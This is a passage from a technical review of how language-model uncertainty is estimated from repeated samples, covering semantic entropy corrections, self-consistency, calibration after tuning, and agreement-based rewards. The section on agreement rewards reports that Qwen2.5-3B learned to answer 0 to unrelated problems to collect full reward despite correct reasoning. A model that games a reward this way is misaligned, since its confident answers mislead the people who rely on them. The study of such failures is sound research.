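| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The estimated entropy is also too low on average. With two answers at 0.8 and 0.2, the average estimate from ten samples is 0.44 nats instead of 0.50. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) traces knowledge of this bias to a 1955 paper by Miller and describes the bias as sometimes severe. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives a simple correction, which is to add (M − 1)/2S to the estimate, where M is the number of possible answers and S is the number of samples. In this example the correction is 1/20, or 0.05 nats, which is nearly the whole error.

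Researchers don't know how many answers a model could give. If they count only the answers they have seen, M is 1 when all ten samples agree, so the correction is zero in the case where the estimate is most misleading.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few captured insects. A common solution, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of answers that occurred exactly once by the number of samples to estimate the total probability of unseen answers. If nine replies name Fincher and one names Tarantino, this estimate is 0.1. The Chao–Shen estimator then reduces the observed shares by 10%, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.09. It also divides each answer's term in the entropy formula by the chance that an answer with that probability would appear in the sample, which is 61% for Tarantino. These corrections raise the entropy estimate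 from 0.33 to 0.53 nats.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* tested such corrections on five open models. Since nobody knows the true entropy, it used the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the reference. Its method combines the Chao–Shen formula with a different estimate of the number of possible meanings. On BioASQ, a set of life-science questions that can have many correct answers, this method reduced the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. Weighting by token probabilities did not remove the bias, because the weighted estimate also ignores meanings that never appeared in the samples.

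McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, proposed another correction. It estimates the unseen probability as the value that, if true, would lead a sample of this size to miss about that much on average. In simulations with ten samples and 20 to 50 equally likely answers, the average error fell from 1.39 nats to 0.49. McCabe and Huang note that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and theirs also stays at zero when all the samples agree.

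Better estimates of entropy have brought only small gains in detecting errors. Across five models and six sets of questions, McCabe and Huang's correction and four older ones all had a higher average AUROC than the standard versions of semantic entropy. The five corrections' averages differed by less than 0.001, even though their errors in estimating entropy differed widely in the simulations.

### Choosing samples more carefully

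In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) put a probability distribution over the unknown entropy and update it after each reply, so they can draw more samples for harder questions. Their method needed 59% of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues used to reach the same AUROC. It is useful even with a single sample, for which the discrete entropy is always zero.

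Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for different answers. After the model writes a reply, an entailment classifier identifies the words that matter most to the reply's meaning. A program replaces one of these words with a fairly likely alternative, and the model completes the sentence from there. If the reply is that Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity, the program might change "Einstein" to "Schweitzer". An uncertain model may then credit Schweitzer with the theory, whereas a confident one may write that Schweitzer didn't propose it but Einstein did.

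Because the program forced the replacement word, it weights the new reply by the probability that the model gave that word. Aichberger and colleagues derive this weight from an assumption about where the replacement occurs, and they say the assumption is strong and needs further study. After ten replies on CoQA, the method found 74% more clusters than ordinary sampling. For the largest model, it raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, but only from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA.

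### A stronger favourite can have a higher entropy

Since entropy describes the whole distribution, it can rank two questions differently from the strength of their favourite answers. Suppose that a model gives two answers to one question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats

On another question, its favourite answer has a probability of 0.85 and fifteen rivals have 0.01 each:

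−(0.85 ln 0.85 + 15 × 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.83 nats

If these probabilities were credences, the model would be 85% sure of its answer to the second question and 60% sure of its answer to the first, but the second question's higher semantic entropy would mark it as the more uncertain one. This cannot happen when both questions have only two possible answers, because entropy then always falls as the more likely answer's probability rises.

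The entropy is still a valid measure of how many possibilities remain open. An entropy of 0.83 nats corresponds to a choice among about 2.3 equally likely answers, and 0.67 nats to a choice among just under two. Someone deciding whether to trust the most likely answer needs its probability instead.

With ten samples, the bias happens to restore the correct order of the two questions. Most of the fifteen rivals never appear, so the average estimate for the second question is about 0.47 nats, compared with 0.62 for the first. A correction that brought both estimates closer to the truth would again rank the question with the stronger favourite as more uncertain. This may be one reason why more accurate entropy estimates improve AUROC so little.

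### Counting the meanings

The number of clusters is a cruder score because it ignores their sizes. A five-to-five split and a nine-to-one split both score 2. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, the cluster count still predicted errors almost as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but not on CoQA.

Later versions also allow for meanings that did not appear in the samples. The Good–Turing method multiplies the number of observed meanings by n/(n − s), where n is the number of samples and s is the number of meanings seen only once. For nine Fincher replies and one Tarantino reply, this gives 2 × 10/9, or about 2.2. EigV, the network score that did well in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, works as a continuous count, so two partly similar replies count as between one and two meanings.

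In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size*, EigV and a hybrid of EigV with the Good–Turing count detected wrong answers better than every direct estimate of semantic entropy. Only Kernel Language Entropy, the similarity-based score of Nikitin and colleagues, performed as well. EigV also ranked first in McCabe and Huang's experiments. A count is even further from a credence than entropy is, because an answer sampled once changes it as much as one sampled often. Since a count can still detect wrong answers well, a high AUROC doesn't show that a score measures how strongly the model favours its answer.

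### Scores from logits

When all the samples agree, there is one cluster, the entropy is zero and the top share is 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for such cases that uses the logits instead of the token probabilities that softmax computes from them. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two tokens with logits of 5 and 3. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, is useful because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has trained on extensively.

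Their method samples and clusters replies in the usual way, and then scores a cluster C as

U(C) = −(1/n) × (sum of the mean logits of the replies in C)

where n is the total number of replies and the mean logit of a reply is the average over its tokens. A lower score means less uncertainty. The formula amounts to multiplying the cluster's share by its average logit and changing the sign. A cluster with nine of ten replies and an average logit of 20 therefore scores −18.

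Ma and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and on a set of factual questions in Chinese. On questions where all the replies fell into one cluster, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.50, while Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Over all questions, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy.

On the single-cluster questions, the share is always 1, so the gain must come from the logits. Across all questions, some of the gain may come from using the share instead of the entropy. Ma and colleagues compared their score only with semantic entropy, so they didn't test whether ordinary token probabilities would separate the single-cluster answers equally well.

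Training does not fix the scale of the logits, and that scale carries information only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network. A logit-based score may therefore help predict errors, but it has no natural interpretation as a number between 0 and 1.

### Calibration from a finite number of samples

The top share is a better candidate for a credence, since it applies to one answer and lies between 0 and 1. However, it is too high on average in a small sample. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, ten samples will usually split unevenly, and the larger share is 62% on average. Using the same samples to pick the top answer and measure its share favours whichever answer came up more often by chance, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Small samples also lower the entropy on average, so both measures make the model look too certain.

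*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects estimates of calibration by comparing the ordinary top share with a held-out version. The held-out version picks the most common answer in one half of the samples and measures its share in the other half. This share is an unbiased estimate of the picked answer's probability. But that answer is sometimes not the model's most probable one, so on average the held-out share underestimates the probability of the most probable answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, ten samples give an average top share of 0.65 and an average held-out share of 0.54.

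Both errors approach zero as the number of samples, n, grows. Wang and colleagues prove that the errors shrink very quickly when one answer is well ahead, but only in proportion to 1/√n when the top two are close. Halving the error on a close question therefore takes about four times as many samples.

They then drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of difficult factual and expert questions. The held-out share had a lower expected calibration error than the ordinary top share in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.006 and 0.020. It also had a lower error than the model's stated confidence in 12 of the 15.

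These models were overconfident, so any method that lowers the scores will tend to reduce the calibration error, whether or not it better estimates the model's answer distribution. Wang and colleagues show that when the top two answers are moderately close, the held-out share can have the lower calibration error and still be further from the value that unlimited sampling would give.

With 50 samples, the choice between the two versions matters little compared with the overconfidence. The calibration error of the held-out share ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, and the two versions converged from opposite sides as the number of samples grew, so more sampling would not have made the shares match the accuracy. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average top share of 83.5%, but only 48.2% of its answers were correct.

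## How training shapes the spread of answers

Claude Opus 4.6's most common answers on SimpleQA were right far less often than their frequency across samples would suggest. Base models are much better calibrated. When a base model gives an answer in 70% of its samples, that answer is right about 70% of the time, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for this match and predicts which kinds of later training will disrupt it.

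### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

A model scores best in training when its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so calibration follows for a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter. But replies with different wording can give the same answer, and training never compares their meanings.

Nakkiran and colleagues start with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and a reply and returns one of a limited number of classes. To study meaning, they use a function that puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class, though B could just as well sort replies by length. The model's confidence on a question, c, is the total probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated with respect to B if, for every value of c,

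average of (y − c) over all questions with confidence c = 0

where y is 1 if the correct answer belongs to the model's most likely class and 0 if it does not. When the classes are meanings, this is semantic calibration.

The main idea is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement unused. Suppose that a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that this answer is right on only 60% of them. The choice of answer then contributes an average loss of

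−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696 nats

If the model scaled down every reply that gives the top answer, so that together they had a probability of 0.6, and scaled up the rest, the loss would be

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673 nats

The rest of the loss comes from wording and stays the same, because replies with the same meaning keep their relative probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training a base model makes all the improvements that are easy to learn.

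Whether this one is easy to learn is less obvious, because a model chooses tokens rather than answers. To make the adjustment, it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 − g + 0.64g

and rescale. Here g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up giving the top answer, and 0.64 is the factor that turns odds of 7 to 3 into odds of 6 to 4. Suppose the question is who directed *Fight Club* and the top answer is Fincher. The token "David" has a g of about 1, so its factor is 0.64, while "Quentin" has a g of 0 and a factor of 1. The token "The" might begin "The film was directed by", and if 70% of such replies go on to name Fincher, its factor is 0.75. To get this factor right, the network needs an estimate of which name it will write several words later.

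The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to reply, even if it cannot identify the correct answer. Whether the model can also state that distribution when asked is a separate question, discussed later.

Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful adjustments is fully proved. For the other steps, Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker claims and rely on a plausible assumption about training. The theory also covers only the top answer's share. They do not expect the whole answer distribution to be calibrated, because with many possible answers there are too many adjustments to learn. Semantic entropy depends on the whole distribution, so the theory supports self-consistency more directly than semantic entropy.

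Finally, the questions have to resemble the training text. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, probably fails this condition. If most people who write about a topic repeat a myth, a model that matches their frequencies will repeat it too, and the share of samples that give its most common answer will reflect how popular the myth is.

### Base models, tuned models and reasoning

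The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer immediately, but that reinforcement learning and similar methods may break this calibration because they do not minimise next-token loss. It also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning may break calibration, because a model cannot predict its answer before working through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, a chain of reasoning. The models answered every question 50 times at temperature 1, and the researchers compared the top share with the accuracy of the top answer. These are the calibration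 errors of three models on OpenMathInstruct, measured with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error:

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

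Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered immediately. Their calibration did not depend on accuracy, since a weak model can be calibrated if its answers are scattered on the many questions it gets wrong.

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model's repeated answers to a question almost always agree and are almost always wrong. The selection of replies may have contributed to such an extreme value. Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded the long replies, so the remaining ones may not be typical. The sentence column does not have this problem, and its errors are about 0.5, still some 20 times those of the base models.

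A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to show which stage of training harms calibration. The model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example replies with the same next-token loss as before. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

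Reasoning had a different effect on base models, which became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. In the earlier example about Henry's bike trip, 61% of the chains reached the right answer. On a hundred such problems, the top answer would have an average share of 0.61 but would be right every time. After tuning, reasoning models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. The next section covers the errors they repeat.

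To test the proposed mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a LoRA adapter, a small trainable component, to five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained the adapter to predict the unmodified model's final answer from the question alone, then measured how far its predictions were from the model's real answer distribution on GSM8K. The model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted well. The poor predictions came from the reasoning prompts and from the smallest model when it wrote full sentences. This fits the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and prompt. Reasoning prompts also differ from the others in ways besides how predictable the answer is, so the correlation could have another cause.

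Other results support the contrast between base and tuned models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording the questions did not substantially improve the calibration of the Llama 2 base model, so its answers to a single wording were already a good measure of its uncertainty. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes poor calibration to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since developers who train for such scores reward confident guessing.

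Even base models may lose their calibration over long texts. In training, a model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote, but when it generates, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the entropy of each step matches the model's loss at first and then rises as the text gets longer. The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found for short answers may therefore not extend to long ones, such as biographies.

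### How much variety alignment removes

The overconfidence of tuned models raises the question of how often their samples stop varying altogether. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, took ten samples per question at temperature 1 and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one cluster. These are the results for 200 questions from TruthfulQA:

| Model | Training | All ten in one cluster | Average number of clusters |
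|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | Fine-tuning and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B (from Llama) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 8B (from Llama) | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

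On the full set of 790 questions, the tuned Qwen model's sampled answers all fell into a single cluster 40% of the time. Semantic entropy cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions, but the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities still did so weakly (AUROC 0.603). In a smaller test, raising the temperature to 1.5 still left 38% of the questions with one cluster, compared with 62% at a temperature of 0.3.

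Liu attributes the difference to preference training, arguing that it removes the variety between replies but leaves much of the uncertainty within each reply. The average entropy per token fell from 1.175 nats in the base version of Mistral to 0.776 nats in Zephyr. Zephyr therefore kept 66% of the entropy, while Liu reports that the diversity of its answers collapsed.

The figures for Zephyr do not show such a collapse. Its answers formed a single cluster on only 4% of questions, and its average semantic entropy fell from 2.170 to 1.897 nats. It therefore kept 87% of its answer entropy, a larger share than it kept of its token entropy. This comparison may understate the loss of variety, because ten samples cannot give an entropy above 2.30 nats and the base model was already close to that limit. Qwen3-14B did lose most of its answer entropy, which fell from 2.158 to 0.832 nats, but the 66%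 does not come from that model. It is therefore plausible that Qwen preserved its token entropy while its answers collapsed, but these measurements do not establish it.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on how Liu decided which replies match. To compare base and tuned models, Liu counted two replies as the same if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. A model that words one point ten different ways can then get ten clusters, which may be why the base models average more than nine. Part of the contrast may come from tuned models writing in a more uniform style. For the tuned Qwen model, entailment classifiers put all the replies in one cluster on 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, while a method based on embeddings did so on 79% of the full set. The single-cluster rate also depends on the length of the replies. When Liu raised the limit from 40 to 200 tokens in a test with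 50 questions, the rate by character overlap fell from 32% to 8%.

The drop in variety can be an improvement. When Liu asked a tuned Mistral model what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten replies correctly said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. A base model that sometimes repeated a myth instead would score higher on diversity but be less useful.

### Asked for a 70/30 draw

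A model that always gives the same reply to a factual question may simply know the answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ruled out this explanation by telling models how often to give each answer. They were interested in simulated opinion polls, in which researchers ask a model to play many different respondents and treat each reply as a random draw from what such people would say.

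They asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. Other distributions gave much the same result:

| Requested shares | Shares in 200 replies |
|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

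GPT-4o's answers did depend on the instruction. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, the model switched from always answering A to always answering B. In the third case, it never chose the three options with a probability of zero, but it also never chose the last option, which should have come up half the time.

The problem lies in the model's token probabilities, not in the sampling. Across the targets, the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, a user would need a temperature of nearly 17 to get a 70/30 split, but the highest setting available was 2, at which B would still come up only about once in 1,100 replies. GPT-4o did no better when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of its replies, and when Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

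Yet GPT-4o could describe the distribution it failed to follow. When the researchers asked for the probabilities in a single reply, it correctly gave 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. They compared the two abilities using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For example, the distance between 70/30 and 100/0 is 0.30. Over five targets, the average distance was 0.43 to 0.52 for eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, even when they included examples or told the model to follow an algorithm step by step. It was 0.03 for two prompts that asked for a description.

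Jang and colleagues call this a split between what the model knows and what it does, but GPT-4o only had to report the figures 70 and 30, which were in the prompt. A correct description of its own answer distribution would have been 1.00 for A and 0.00 for B. In their test on 100 real survey questions, GPT-4o likewise described the opinions of the American public, not its own answers. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 for simulated respondents. Neither test shows whether a model can report how its own samples would vary.

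To find out where the failure comes from, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were far from perfect, and all three failed on both of the targets with five unequal options. OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training, allows a finer comparison:

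| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0.442 |

More training does not by itself have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that continued next-token training on trillions more tokens, largely for coding, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.198. Jang and colleagues also added the difference between the tuned and base models' weights to the base model in varying proportions. For Qwen2.5, adding all of the difference raised the distance to 0.459, and adding 125% of it raised the distance to 0.519.

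Supervised fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the rise in OLMo-2, but it did little harm to Mistral's calibration in experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities. Fine-tuning examples typically pair a request with one good reply, so they teach little about how to vary replies on request. A model trained on them can learn to settle on one option when a user asks for a random choice, yet remain as unsure as before about who won a football match in 1974. For the same reason, GPT-4o's failure to follow a 70/30 instruction does not show that its samples are uninformative on factual questions.

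Models' failure to sample from stated distributions is not permanent. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) treats such sampling as a skill that models can learn. It fine-tuned 12 models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others.

### When agreement earns the reward

Preference training reduces the spread as a side effect, but some developers deliberately reward agreement among replies. Reinforcement learning usually needs correct answers to compare with the model's replies, and these are expensive to collect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that don't need them. One method rewards replies that match the majority answer. Another groups the replies by meaning and gives each one a reward equal to its group's share of all the replies, so the confidence score used in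 self-consistency becomes a training target.

If the answers have shares of p₁, p₂ and so on, a reply earns on average

p₁² + p₂² + …

The reward is 0.5 for an even split between two answers, 0.82 for a nine-to-one split and 1 for unanimity, whatever the answer is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in the majority-vote version, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1 even if that answer is wrong.

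He et al. conclude that all such methods sharpen the preferences a model already has. This helps at first if the answers the model prefers are mostly right, but in their experiments performance rose and then fell with every method. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems and found that the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster when the reward was based on voting than when it was based on the correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

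In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. On a question about a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct mass of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. All its replies agreed, so it received the full reward, and self-consistency would assign the answer 100% confidence.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that a model may settle on one answer for every problem because a general bias towards that answer earns a reward on all of them at once, while a change that affects only one problem earns a reward only there. This fits an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. However, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes replace checked answers in training, though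 it acknowledges that researchers have not settled when this works.

### Training wrong answers to scatter

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use correct answers and reward agreement only among right replies. The model answers each training question eight times, and each reply earns

y + λ[ya + (1 − y)(1 − a)]

where y is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of the other seven replies that agree with it, and λ sets the weight of the second part. A right reply earns more if others agree with it, and a wrong reply earns more if they don't.

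Suppose five replies correctly name Fincher, two name Tarantino and one names Coppola, and λ is 1. Each Fincher reply receives a reward of 1 + 4/7, or 1.57. Each Tarantino reply receives 0.86, and the Coppola reply receives 1.00 because no other reply shares its mistake. Without the first y in the formula, each Fincher reply would receive only 0.57, less than either wrong answer. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on the second part of the formula alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%.

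The full reward can also discourage the correct answer on questions that the model rarely gets right. Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If all eight replies differ and one is right, then at the end of training the right reply receives a reward of 1.0 and each wrong one receives 1.2.

Overall, though, the method did what its designers intended. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on new questions from that set and three others. To turn semantic entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1, they used exp(−entropy), which gives 0.72 for a nine-to-one split. These are the averages over the four sets:

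| Model | Measure | Before | Reward for right answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | Calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| Mistral 7B | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

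Rewarding right answers alone hardly changed the average calibration error, perhaps because these models had already been instruction-tuned. The full reward led to slightly lower accuracy in some cases than rewarding right answers alone. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 19% to 27% with the full reward and to 31% when only right answers counted. Four other ways of scoring the same samples also gave better results than before in nearly every comparison, so the improvement did not depend on semantic entropy.

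After this training, the spread predicts errors better, but it arises differently. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, a base model's answers vary because its training text left the answer uncertain, and nobody designed that variation as a signal. Wrong answers from the models of Yu and colleagues vary partly because training rewarded variation. A model that used to give the same wrong date every time might now give eight different dates without having learned anything new about the event.

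Training may have brought out doubts the model already had. The gains on question sets outside the training data give this some support, because the model could not have memorised which of those questions to give varied answers to and must have used some general sign that it was likely to be wrong. But a sign that an answer is likely to be wrong need not be a doubt about that answer. The model could have learned that it often gets questions about obscure people wrong and that training rewards varied answers to them. The spread would then work like a stated confidence of 40%, expressed through varied answers instead of a number.

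## Agreement on wrong answers and disagreement without doubt

A model asked fifteen times for the capital of Australia may answer Sydney every time. Asked fifteen times to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, it may say Elsa ten times and Anna five times. Semantic entropy is zero for the wrong answers about Australia and 0.64 nats for the right answers about *Frozen*. A model's answers can therefore vary more when it has complete knowledge than when it is wrong.

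### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term self-consistent error for a wrong answer that a model repeats every time. In their test, the model answers a question once by greedy decoding and then 15 times at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entail one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. The label depends partly on chance, since a model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 will repeat it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time.

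Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors by nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

They then tested error detectors on four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built one test in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent, with equal numbers of wrong answers in both. These are the ranges of AUROC:

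| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy's failure on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, none can rank as more uncertain than a right answer, and at best they tie. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because each tie counts as half. The high scores on inconsistent errors overstate how well entropy detects errors overall, because that test leaves out the errors entropy cannot find. If a fifth of Llama's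 errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the scores of 0.46 on those errors and 0.88 on the inconsistent ones would combine to about 0.80.

The other rows are more informative because those methods do not depend on samples disagreeing, yet they still did worse on repeated errors. Repeated errors are harder to distinguish from right answers using the model's token probabilities, or even its hidden states.

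Semantic entropy is also a weak signal of error on common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computed it from five samples per question on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers on hidden states.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer and trained a second classifier on that model's hidden states. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. *Uncovering Confident Failures* similarly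 adds a term for disagreement among several models of similar size. Using other models is a sensible way to find errors, but their hidden states and answers are not evidence of how sure the first model is of its own answer.

Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded such cases by limiting their claim to confabulations. They argue that systematic errors need separate treatment because they have different causes, despite similar symptoms. This fairly answers the charge that the method fails at its own task. It is less help to someone interpreting a single low entropy score, since well-known facts and ingrained mistakes both produce unanimous answers. If the trend that Tan and colleagues found continues, confabulations will make up a shrinking share of errors.

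Agreement can still be the best signal available. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an Apple on-device language model whose stated confidence averaged about 99%. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC 0.194 higher than the best signal from a single answer on TriviaQA, and 0.108 higher on GSM8K.

### How reasoning concentrates errors

Voting among reasoning chains works best when faulty chains end in different answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested whether they do. Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights, so any difference between the modes comes from the reasoning, not from different training. The study used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, with four other models for comparison. It collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in every setting, or 74,944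 in total, half of them from the Qwen models.

For each problem, the study calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = (n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers that give each particular wrong answer. If a model gets Henry's bike trip wrong five times, answering 40 three times and 35 and 20 once each, C is 6/20, or 0.3. If all five wrong answers are 40, C is 1. These are the averages:

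| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

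In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the averages come from partly different problems, and the problems they still got wrong might have more tempting wrong answers. But the result also held on the problems where both modes produced at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

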